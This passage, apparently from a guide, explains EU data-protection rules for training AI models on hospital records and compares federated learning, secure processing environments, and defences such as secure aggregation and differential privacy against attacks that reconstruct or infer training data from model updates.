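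The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines limit how far a recipient can rely on the judgment. A processor takes the controller's perspective, so if the hospitals hire the company to build a model for them, the records are personal data for the company too. If the company works for its own purposes, the test considers its own means of identifying patients, including help it could realistically obtain from others. If the company is reasonably likely to send the records to someone who may be able to identify patients, the records become personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the company.

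In the joint project, the company would have trouble arguing that it cannot obtain the key, since it works closely with the hospitals that hold it. The law is also still developing. The law firm Kennedys wrote, in *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, that the judgment does not fully match the EDPB's January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation.

### What the Data Omnibus would change

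The Data Omnibus would write some of these answers into the GDPR. The Commission and the Council, whose position Cornelißen describes, disagree on several of them:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for developing and operating AI | Legitimate interests (Article 88c) | Legitimate interests (Article 88bis) |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
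| Residual sensitive data in AI | Permitted with safeguards | Permitted only if incidental and residual, with a duty to delete |
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the organisation itself can identify the person | Unchanged |
| Pseudonymised data | Commission may set criteria | New Article 25a, with guidance from the EDPB |

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person who objects to processing based on legitimate interests must give reasons from their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Under the Commission's proposal, the person would not have to give reasons.

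The Council would require a company to delete any sensitive data it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is close to the EDPB's approach to scraping, but it would be based on the regulation instead of an analogy with search engines.

Article 25a would put part of *EDPS v SRB* into law. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people they describe. The data would count as personal again if that party passed them to someone who could identify those people, and processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. Companies that buy pseudonymised training data would benefit most, but they would need evidence that they cannot identify anyone, and they would have to control where the data go next.

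In April 2026 the Council presidency proposed dropping the article on the legal ground. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), the article would add no legal certainty because data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground. Several governments also objected to a rule for one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral, and doubted whether developers could honour an unconditional right to object. By October the Council had restored the article without the unconditional right.

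Supporters want clear rules that hold across the EU. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, issued with other industry associations, argues that overlapping and contradictory data rules create unnecessary costs and hamper innovation, and urges governments not to weaken the proposal. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) favoured the Commission's definition of personal data and objected that the Council was moving reforms into recitals and guidance while giving the EDPB more power. Article 25a partly addresses this objection, though the EDPB would still explain what counts as effective pseudonymisation. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, defended the Council's position as simplification that maintains high standards.

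The privacy organisation noyb calls the same text "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. The organisation expects large American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data.

The claim that such processing would become automatically lawful goes too far if Cornelißen's reading is correct, because legitimate interests must still be balanced against the interests of the people concerned. noyb's point about the safeguards is better supported, since the Council's text refers to the right to object and the controller's general duty to take measures, which both already apply. Even if the article adds no new permission or protection, courts could take it as a sign that AI development deserves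 extra weight in the balance.

In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor concentrated on the definition of personal data, urging the legislature to reject the Commission's version because it would narrow the concept. The Council's first draft removed that change and the Commission's power to set criteria for pseudonymisation. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed both deletions in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The supervisory authorities have less reason to object to Article 25a, which leaves the definition unchanged and gives them the task of explaining it. The article could still have a similar effect for companies that receive coded data, depending on how strictly the EDPB judges whether a recipient can identify people.

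## Training a model where the data are held

The hospitals have chosen their data and can now plan the training itself. Several designs fit recital 69's phrase about bringing algorithms to the data, and they differ mainly in what leaves each site:

| Design | What the site does | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning across institutions | Trains a full copy of the model | Parameters or updates, in every round |
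| Federated learning across devices | Each phone trains a copy on its user's data | Updates from a changing selection of phones |
| Split learning | Runs the first part of the model | Intermediate values for every record |
| A model that visits sites in turn | Trains the model and passes it on | Parameters, from one site to the next |
| Secure processing environment | Prepares the records | Records go into a protected system, and only checked results come out |
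| Separately trained modules | Trains its own part of a larger model | One finished module |

Federated learning usually involves a central server, though sites can also exchange parameters directly. In the simplest case, every site holds the same fields about different people, as the hospitals do. Sites may instead hold different fields about the same people, as when a hospital holds diagnoses and a pharmacy holds prescriptions. These sites have to match each person's records before training, which makes the project considerably harder.

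Split learning divides a neural network, a model made of successive layers of calculation, between the hospital and the company. The hospital runs the first layers on a patient's record and sends the resulting numbers to the company's server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients that the hospital needs to adjust its layers. This suits a site with weak computers. However, the hospital sends out a separate set of numbers for every patient, whereas a federated update usually combines many patients. In the basic version, the server also needs each patient's urgency level.

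In the Personal Health Train, a concept from Dutch health research, programs are the trains and hospitals are the stations. Each hospital decides which programs to admit and which data they may read. In the sequential version, the model trains at hospital A, then moves with its new parameters to hospital B and then to hospital C. Nobody has to combine updates, but the last hospital tends to influence the model most, so the model may need to visit all the hospitals several times.

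### Local training still needs a legal ground

A hospital that trains a model on its own server is processing its patients' data under the GDPR, even if no outsider sees a record. The European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's supervisory authority make this point in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025). The hospital needs a valid legal basis, and it must inform patients, minimise the data it uses and keep them secure. Because these are health data, it also needs an exception that allows it to use them.

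Federated learning reduces what the hospitals share, which can help them show in the impact assessment that the project is proportionate. However, the two authorities warn against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous.

### Federated averaging step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging, which is still the usual starting point. For the hospitals, it works like this:

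1. The company's server sends every hospital the same model with the same parameters.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters and the number of records it used.
4. The server calculates a weighted average of the parameters.
5. The server sends out the average, and the next round begins. Training stops when further rounds no longer improve the results.

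The formula for the average is:

*w* = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *n*) *w*<sub>k</sub>

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is a parameter's value at hospital *k* after local training, *n*<sub>k</sub> is that hospital's number of records and *n* is the total. The sign Σ means that the server adds up the results for all hospitals.

Hospital A has 6,000 of the 10,000 records, so its weight is 0.6. Hospital B's weight is 0.3 and hospital C's is 0.1. Suppose a parameter has reached 0.50 at A, 0.80 at B and 1.10 at C. The server calculates the new shared value as 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.11 = 0.65. It does the same for every other parameter.

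The hospitals could also send only the changes. If the round began at 0.60, the changes are −0.10, +0.20 and +0.50. Adding their weighted average, +0.05, to 0.60 again gives 0.65.

If each hospital took a single training step on all its records before averaging, the result would be the same as one step on the pooled records, because the slope of the pooled error is the weighted average of the hospitals' slopes. But training this way would take a great many rounds. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps between averages and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in their tests, though the result no longer exactly matches pooled training.

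The shared starting point matters because two neural networks can solve the same task with very different parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random values, the averaged model performed poorly. When both had started from the same values, the averaged model had a lower error on the full training set than either original model.

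### What goes wrong, and the usual remedies

Hospitals treat different patients. Hospital C's value of 1.10 may be right for an older population but wrong for patients at the other two hospitals. If each hospital trains for a long time between averages, its copy of the model fits its own patients more and more closely, and the averaged model may not work well for any of them. The simplest remedy is to average more often.

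Another remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. Suppose hospital C's error is (*w* − 1.10)² and the shared value is 0.65. Without a penalty, C would move to 1.10. With a penalty of (*w* − 0.65)², the total is lowest at 0.875, halfway between the two. Other methods, such as FedAdam, change how the server applies the combined update. Each hospital can also train the finished model a little further on its own patients' data and keep that version for itself.

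Sites sometimes drop out. If hospital C's server fails during the round, the weights of A and B become two thirds and one third, and the average falls from 0.65 to 0.60. Missing one round does little harm because C can rejoin in the next, but if C misses most rounds, the model learns almost nothing from C's patients. The partners should set a deadline and a minimum number of sites for each round, and keep a log of which sites took part.

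The amount of data each hospital transfers depends on the size of the model. A triage formula with 50 parameters of four bytes each takes 200 bytes per transfer. A language model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, which every hospital has to download and upload in every round.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this traffic by keeping the original model fixed and training small additions to it. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, LoRA might train two narrow blocks of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, and add their product to the original. That means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut communication by 98.5% this way in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*.

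When sites are weighted by their number of records, large ones can outweigh small ones. With equal weights, the shared value in the example would be 0.80 instead of 0.65, but each patient at hospital C would count six times as much as a patient at hospital A. Weighting by records suits partners who want the best average result over all patients. Equal weights may be better if every hospital must reach an acceptable standard. Either way, the partners should measure accuracy separately at each hospital, because hospital C's results barely affect the overall figure.

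### Results from hospitals

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Their model processes each stay as a sequence of events, as a language model processes words. It predicts 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator, from the first 24 hours of the stay. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

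Models trained and tested within one health system had an average AUC of 0.810, and a model trained on the pooled records reached 0.816. This difference is so small that even a perfect substitute for pooling could have added little at these large sites. In a comparison with shorter training, federated averaging came close to pooled training and made most of its gains within five to ten rounds. Federated training helped most where data were scarce, and local models became competitive at about 3,000 training examples.

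Shared training also helps a company that wants to sell its model elsewhere. When Burkhart and colleagues moved their single-site models to another health system, the average AUC fell by 0.025, from 0.810 to 0.785, while the AUC of a more conventional type of model fell by 0.079.

Small hospitals also gained most in Brazil. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models for 17,022 patients in 21 hospitals, and found that the substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The average AUC rose by about 0.06 for a neural network and 0.05 for a method that combines many decision trees, but by only 0.0018 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The triage project's model may have only a few dozen parameters, so it too could gain little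 from federated training.

*Exploring the limits of localization* reports more favourable results from a national network of American surgical centres. A model trained on data pooled from several centres outperformed local models at every centre in predicting kidney injury after surgery, and a federated model did so at the vast majority. The benefit was again largest at hospitals with few cases, and each additional hospital added less than the one before.

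*Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compares all three approaches hospital by hospital. The models estimated the sacral slope, the tilt of the bone at the base of the spine. The table gives the average error in degrees, so lower is better:

| Hospital (code used in the study) | Its own model | Federated averaging | Pooled training |
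|---|---|---|---|
| BCN, larger dataset | 5.87 | 5.05 | 6.86 |
| BOR, larger dataset | 6.51 | 4.87 | 6.55 |
| IST, fewer images | 11.14 | 5.42 | 5.15 |
| MAD, fewer images | 16.49 | 6.93 | 7.04 |

Errors varied widely between patients, so the small differences in this table mean little. The improvement at the two hospitals with fewer images is much clearer. The researchers also tried FedProx and FedOpt, a family of methods that includes FedAdam, and both did worse than plain averaging. FedAdam was also substantially worse in the study by Burkhart and colleagues. A team should therefore try plain averaging before anything more elaborate.

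Federated learning is unlikely to succeed when even training on pooled data barely works. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* concerns scans of patients with pancreatic cancer. On the test patients from Berlin, the pooled model had a balanced accuracy of 0.554, compared with 0.418 for the researchers' own federated method and 0.386 for the single-site model. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers concluded that their method recovers much of the pooled model's performance, but the Berlin figures do not support this.

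Most of these comparisons have a practical limitation, because measuring exactly what a project loses by not pooling its data requires pooling the data. Hospitals that cannot do this must rely on published studies or simulate the situation with one hospital's records, as hospital A did in its pilot.

### Results from phones

Google has used federated learning for years to improve Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the original system and its replacement.

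In the original system, phones that were charging and connected to Wi-Fi trained a small language model on their users' typing and sent back updates. Training a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. During that time 35.5 million phones were available, but only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, had a better chance of taking part, so the model could learn more from some people's habits than from others'.

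In the new system, the phone uploads the training data themselves to Google in encrypted form. Only a trusted execution environment can decrypt them. This is an isolated part of a server's processor that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log of the programs that may process the data. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

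Daly and colleagues then tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the number of corrections were about the same as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The new model's limit on how much one person's data could affect it was also three times as strict. The experiment compared two Google systems, so it gives no figure for ordinary pooled training or for a model trained on a single phone.

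Google still calls the new system federated learning, under a definition its researchers proposed in 2024 that emphasises users' control over their data more than where the computing happens. But the system does not match recital 69's description of training without transmitting raw data, because the raw data leave the phone in encrypted form. Google could still defend the design under Article 25 of the GDPR, because outsiders can check which programs may read the data, which they could not do with the old server. That defence depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations. So far the system has trained models with up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

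### Results from language models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to find drugs, tests, treatments and illnesses in clinical notes. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. With two sites, the federated model scored 0.850 on one set of notes, and pooled training scored 0.856. With three sites, the largest gap was between 0.803 for the federated model and 0.840 for pooled training.

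On the harder task of linking related items in the same notes, the federated model scored 0.860, while models trained at single sites averaged 0.648. Some of the single-site models had not been trained on notes like those in the test, so the difference probably overstates how much federated training would improve results on a hospital's own patients.

*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) reports that federated fine-tuning also performed nearly as well as pooled training on medical and financial questions, and better than training at a single institution. This evidence is weaker because Sherpa.ai sells a federated learning platform and simulated the institutions by splitting existing datasets.

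The performance lost through federated training can vary greatly between models, so a developer cannot assume that a good result for one will carry over to another. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots from images and written instructions, with the training data divided among eight participants. One model with 3 billion parameters completed 97.5% of its tasks after federated training and 97.0% after pooled training. Another of that size completed 91.0% after federated training and 96.75% after pooled training. A third model, SmolVLA, completed 75.25% after federated training and 90% after pooled training.

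*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research institute Ai2, does not use rounds. Each data owner receives the same public model with 7 billion parameters, copies some of its layers and trains the copy on its own text while the public model stays fixed. The owner then hands over the trained layers as a module. Ai2 joins the modules into one model, in which a component called a router selects the modules that process each piece of text. The modules work together because each was trained to complement the same public model.

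The joined model, with modules for mathematics, code and educational text, averaged 47.8 points over 24 tasks. The public model alone scored 36.9, and models trained on one of the three collections scored between 27.5 and 42.5. Training on all the pooled data gave 51.5 points but required about twice as much computing as the joined model. Training on half the pooled data, with the same computing as the joined model, gave 46.3.

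An owner can later withdraw by removing its module, which is very difficult in ordinary federated learning because the server has mixed everyone's updates. But the module's parameters may retain some of the owner's text. The joined model also takes a lot of computing power to run, because the full version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time.

Shi and colleagues used public or formerly public texts to represent closed collections, so they have not yet shown that the method works with hospital files. Each owner also trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than the three hospitals' records would contain, so the method suits publishers and large archives better.

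### Secure processing environments

In a secure processing environment, the records move to a protected system, where people log in to use them. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, makes this the standard way to reuse health data for research and development. A company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that issues permits. The authority obtains the records from the hospitals and makes them available in the environment. Personal data must be pseudonymised, and patients can opt out without giving a reason.

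Only people named in the permit may enter the environment, and its operator must keep access logs for at least a year. The authority checks every download, because only non-personal data may leave. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. The operator must delete the data within six months after the permit expires. The company is the controller for its work inside the environment, and the authority is its processor.

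These download rules also affect the trained model. If someone could recover patient data from its parameters, the authority could not treat the model as non-personal data and release it on that basis. Federated learning has no such check unless the partners set one up.

Recital 80 of the regulation calls for bringing questions to the data "whenever possible", but *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) treats a single environment that holds all the data as the main case and federated computing as optional. Under its proposal, each site's results can go directly to the user if they are anonymous, such as totals for large groups. Model updates might not be anonymous, so they have to stay within a network of trusted environments. The user receives only the finished model, after the authority has approved its release.

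This specification is non-binding expert advice. The Commission has to adopt the technical requirements by 26 March 2027 (Kennedys, *The European Health Data Space is in force*). Most of the regulation's rules on reusing health data apply only from March 2029. Until then, a project depends on national law and on whether its country already has a suitable environment.

### Choosing between the designs

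Each site should begin by training a model on its own records, since this costs little and shows whether the site needs anyone else's data. The partners can then look for the situation closest to theirs:

| Situation | Design to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every site has thousands of suitable records and needs a model only for itself | Separate local models | Shared training may add very little |
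| Sites have too few records, and pseudonymisation would not protect patients well enough | Federated learning | Small sites gain most, and the records stay where they are |
| A test shows that the recipient could not realistically identify patients from coded records | Pseudonymised pooling | It is cheaper, and one team can inspect all the data |
| The team must link records about the same people or explore the data before choosing a model | Secure processing environment | The data are together, and somebody checks what leaves |
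| Some sites lack the staff or computers for local training | Secure processing environment | Its operator provides the computers and security |
| The data are on millions of phones | Federated learning, or encrypted uploads to protected hardware | No single phone has enough data |
| Owners of very large text collections want to join at different times or be able to withdraw | Separately trained modules | No joint rounds are needed |

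The three hospitals chose federated learning despite its higher cost, but they are a borderline case. Hospital C has the most to gain, while Hospital A contributes most of the records but has little to gain, since accuracy there had almost stopped rising in the pilot. The company has its own reason to pay for shared training because it needs a model that also works in hospitals that contributed no records.

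Before they commit the full budget, the partners could run a trial of ten rounds. Hospital C would compare the shared model with its own on records that neither model was trained on, and no record would have to leave the building. If C sets aside 200 patients for the test, each accuracy figure will have a margin of error of almost five percentage points. Repeating the trial with different patients set aside, until every record has been used once for testing, would reduce the margin to about two points. If the shared model is still no better than C's own model at hospital C, and no better than hospital A's model when a fourth hospital tries both, the partners should not pay for the full system.

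## What model updates reveal and how to protect them

If the three hospitals go ahead with federated learning, their records stay on site, but every update they send out is still computed from patients' data and can reveal it. In the earlier example with a single parameter, training on one patient's data, with a pulse 1.2 times the normal resting rate, raised *w* from 2 to 2.144. Someone who knows the starting value, the step size of 0.1 and the patient's urgency level of 3 can find the pulse *x* by solving 0.1 × 2 × (3 − 2*x*) × *x* = 0.144. The solutions are 1.2 and 0.3. If a normal pulse is 70 beats a minute, 0.3 would mean a pulse of 21, so 1.2 is almost certainly right.

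Patient data is harder to reconstruct from an update that combines many patients. *SoK* (Du, Hu et al., 2024) proves that if a model has fewer parameters than the batch has data values, at least one other set of data produces exactly the same update. Hospital C has 1,000 records with five fields each, or 5,000 values, so a single update to a triage formula with 50 parameters cannot reveal them all.

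An update can still reveal something about an unusual patient. Suppose one parameter belongs to acute porphyria, the illness of the fictional Anna Berg. In a simple formula, training at hospital B changes that parameter only if at least one patient in its data has the illness. If the update shows a change, the company would know that the hospital had treated somebody with porphyria.

Researchers distinguish reconstruction attacks, which recover the content of training records, from membership inference attacks, which determine whether a particular record was among them. Membership alone can be sensitive because, if a model's training data come only from an HIV clinic, it reveals the diagnosis.

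### Reconstructing images, text and tables

*See through Gradients* (2021), an early study, reported that an attacker could recover individual 224 × 224 pixel images in detail from model updates that combined up to 48 images. However, the attacker had access to statistics about the batch that clients normally need not share.

Du and colleagues tested such attacks under more ordinary conditions, with a server that follows the protocol but analyses the updates it receives. Reconstruction worked for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but only early in training. When a client took four training steps before sending its update, the reconstructed images were unrecognisable. Even simple processing, such as rounding the numbers in the update, was an effective defence and preserved the model's accuracy.

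Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker more help by providing an update from a single image, together with its correct label. The attacks recovered at most vague colours from most of the modern image models tested, though they recovered coarse shapes from one. The researchers concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern systems. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but they also strengthened the existing attacks before reporting that these failed. Their conclusion covers only images, and assumes that the server does not tamper with the model and has no image generator trained on similar pictures.

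With text, an attacker can test whether a candidate sentence fits an update and get a yes-or-no answer. *DAGER* (2024) recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from language-model updates.

Averaging the updates of many clients used to be a fairly good defence for text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that overcame it. The attacker is another participant, who receives each new shared model and can work out the average update from it. In one test, the average combined 128 sentences from four other participants, and the attacker recovered 100 of them word for word. The best recovery rate in any of the larger averages was 80.2%. The rate fell to just over 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero in very large averages. The attack works fully on only one family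 of language-model designs.

Hospitals that fine-tune a language model on clinical notes should take this result seriously, especially if there are only a few of them. The result is less relevant to the triage formula, which is not trained on sentences.

Attackers who reconstruct tabular records from model updates have had trouble telling which reconstructions are correct. A wrongly reconstructed pulse of 92 looks as plausible as the true value of 84. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recovers exact records from large batches and certifies which ones are correct. The method works only if the server sends out specially altered parameters and the clients train on them without checking them, then return the result of a single training step.

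*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that such tampering is no serious threat in practice, because clients can detect it with a statistical check of the parameters before training. This argument holds only for hospitals that run the check.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised an independent test of membership inference, using genetic records of soybean plants instead of patients' records. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of a plant's seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was the server, which could query the clients' models and had one client's help.

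*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports that the best attack on one client's model identified 12 of 13 training records and misidentified at most one of 103 other records as training data. The conditions favoured the attacker because the model was trained with 100 passes over a small set of records with very many variables. A triage formula with a few dozen parameters, fitted to data from thousands of patients, should leak much less, but the partners would have to test that.

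### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the sites' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates for one parameter are 5, 7 and 9:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
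| Secret number of A and B | +12 | −12 | | 0 |
| Secret number of A and C | +4 | | −4 | 0 |
| Secret number of B and C | | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Message to the server | 21 | −2 | 2 | 21 |

The company's server receives 21, −2 and 2 and adds them to get 21, the sum of the true updates. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a very large range, so each message looks random. To get a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it, and the server divides the total by 10,000.

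If hospital C drops out after the hospitals have agreed on their secret numbers, the messages from A and B add up to 19 instead of 12, because the 4 and the 3 that they share with C no longer cancel out. Practical protocols let the remaining hospitals reveal these two numbers so that the server can correct the total. In a simple version, C must not send its message after that, because the server could remove the masks and read C's update.

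Secure aggregation also makes tampering easier to detect. The server can publish the masked messages, each with the sender's digital signature, and every hospital can add them up to check that it has received the right shared model.

According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), secure aggregation costs no accuracy and little computing time. However, it does not hide the total, and the total can reveal a good deal:

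- **The group may be too small.** Hospital A can subtract its own 5 from 21 and learn that B and C contributed 16 together. With only two hospitals, each would learn the other's update exactly. If A and B cooperate, they can calculate C's.
- **The group may change.** If C misses a round, the others can compare the totals with and without it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), on a project of pharmaceutical companies, notes that a participant may discover that somebody trained on a certain sample. The participant cannot tell which company it was, as long as all of them take part in every round.
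- **The updates may have too many parameters.** Ngo, Östman and colleagues, in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), found weak protection against membership inference even in a single round. An update with many parameters is hard to hide by adding a few others to it.

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues uses only the average, so secure aggregation would not stop it either. Secure aggregation also does not limit what the finished model reveals about a person. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about a project with data from individual donors. Three hospitals are a small group, so they should treat secure aggregation as protection against the company inspecting each hospital's updates, and little more.

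### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Take a training method *M* and two datasets *D* and *D*′ that are identical except that one includes Anna's record and the other does not. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

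"Pr" means probability, and e is about 2.718. The condition must hold in both directions, whether somebody adds the record or removes it.

The first number, ε (epsilon), limits the factor by which one record can change a probability. Suppose that without Anna's record, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that makes an insurer suspect porphyria. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, her record can raise that chance to at most 1% × 2.718, or about 2.7%. The limit is 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

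The second number, δ (delta), allows a small exception to that factor. A method that published each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose one patient on average. Developers should therefore choose a δ far below one divided by the number of people.

The limit applies only to the effect of Anna's own record. If other patients' data show that people with porphyria often need urgent care, the model may learn this and apply it to her, even if she never took part.

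A stated ε also means little unless the reader knows what counts as one person's data and how many results the developer releases. If the method protects single records and Anna visited the hospital three times, her total limit is 3ε. Losses also accumulate across releases, as *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) explains for location data. Fifty rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 5, though more careful accounting can often prove a lower total.

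### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy during training in two steps. The first, called clipping, limits the size of each person's contribution. Suppose a model has two parameters and the maximum length of a contribution is 2. Anna's record would change the parameters by 3 and 4, which is a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The program multiplies both numbers by 2/5 to get 1.2 and 1.6, which reduces the length to 2. It leaves contributions of length 2 or less unchanged.

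The program then sums the contributions and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit. If the noise typically has a size of 4 and a hospital averages over 1,000 patients, the average shifts by about 0.004. With only 20 patients, it would shift by 0.2, which could obscure what the model should learn. Differential privacy therefore interferes most with learning from small hospitals, which have the most to gain from shared training.

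Clipping alone is not enough to protect model updates. In tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, it did not change the number of stolen sentences, whereas adding noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level they tried.

The hospitals can add less noise if they also use secure aggregation. If each hospital added noise of size 4 to its own sum, the total would contain noise of size 4 × √3, or about 6.9. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each hospital can add noise of about 2.3, and the total again contains noise of size 4. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) describes this combination. The privacy guarantee applies to the sum and depends on every hospital adding its share of the noise.

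Differential privacy also works in central training. A developer who has pooled the data can clip each record's contribution and add noise at every training step. This protects people from those who later use the model, but not from the developer, who still has the records.

### What the noise costs

Bertoli's study measured both sides of the trade-off. The second row comes from a separate simulation with four clients and 50 rounds, in which guessing would be right about 25% of the time:

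| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records the best attack identified, with at most 1% false alarms | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the shared model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

At ε = 200 the model was useful, but an attacker could still identify some of the records. Lowering ε to 10 stopped the attacks but also made the model useless. The attack test included only 13 training records, so the shares of records identified are rough estimates. Data with more records and fewer variables should allow a better compromise between privacy and usefulness.

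The figures also show that formal limits and practical results can differ widely. A limit of ε = 200 guarantees practically nothing, yet the noise stopped most of the attack. Relying on that result would still be risky, because a better attack might succeed.

By contrast, in the live test of Google's keyboard described earlier, a stricter privacy limit made little difference to people's typing. Millions of phones had contributed, so the noise was small compared with what the model learned from all of them.

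Google has also applied the method to a general language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private version of its Gemma model. Differential privacy may do more than lower such a model's accuracy on standard tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns a trade-off between privacy and hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. A hospital considering such a model should therefore check separately for factual errors.

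### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The hospitals encrypt their updates, the company adds them up without being able to read them, and the hospitals decrypt the sum. A hospital that has the key could still read another hospital's update if it obtained the encrypted message, unless decryption requires several key holders to cooperate. Like secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption does not protect the sum after decryption.

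Du and colleagues note that cryptographic methods often require considerably more computation and communication. In the Paillier scheme, with a common key size, one encrypted number takes up 512 bytes. A model with 50 parameters would need about 26 kilobytes, which is negligible. A language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 terabytes per hospital in each round, though developers can reduce this by packing several numbers into one encrypted value.

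The encryption can also fail. In 2020 the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that in CKKS, a popular scheme for approximate calculations, someone who sees decrypted results may be able to work out the secret key. Developers have since introduced countermeasures, such as adding noise to results before sharing them.

Trusted hardware, such as the trusted execution environments behind Google's keyboard, is meant to hide the updates from the server's operator. It is usually much faster than homomorphic encryption, but the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer and check which program is running.

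Researchers have broken this protection repeatedly. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted secrets from Intel's SGX technology. In October 2025, another attack, TEE.fail, extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks. The operator of a server has that access, so if the hospitals want protection from the company itself, the hardware should be in someone else's building.

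### When updates are personal data

The EDPS's 2025 paper on federated learning reduces the legal issue to whether anyone can extract information about an individual in the training data from what the sites exchange. The controller must assess this case by case at the start of the project and, if extraction is possible, adopt suitable safeguards. According to the paper, reconstruction is complicated and would probably work for only a fraction of the data. However, models are more likely to leak training data in the first rounds of local training, so protection that begins later may miss the most revealing updates. The paper is a technical description and does not state an official EDPS position.

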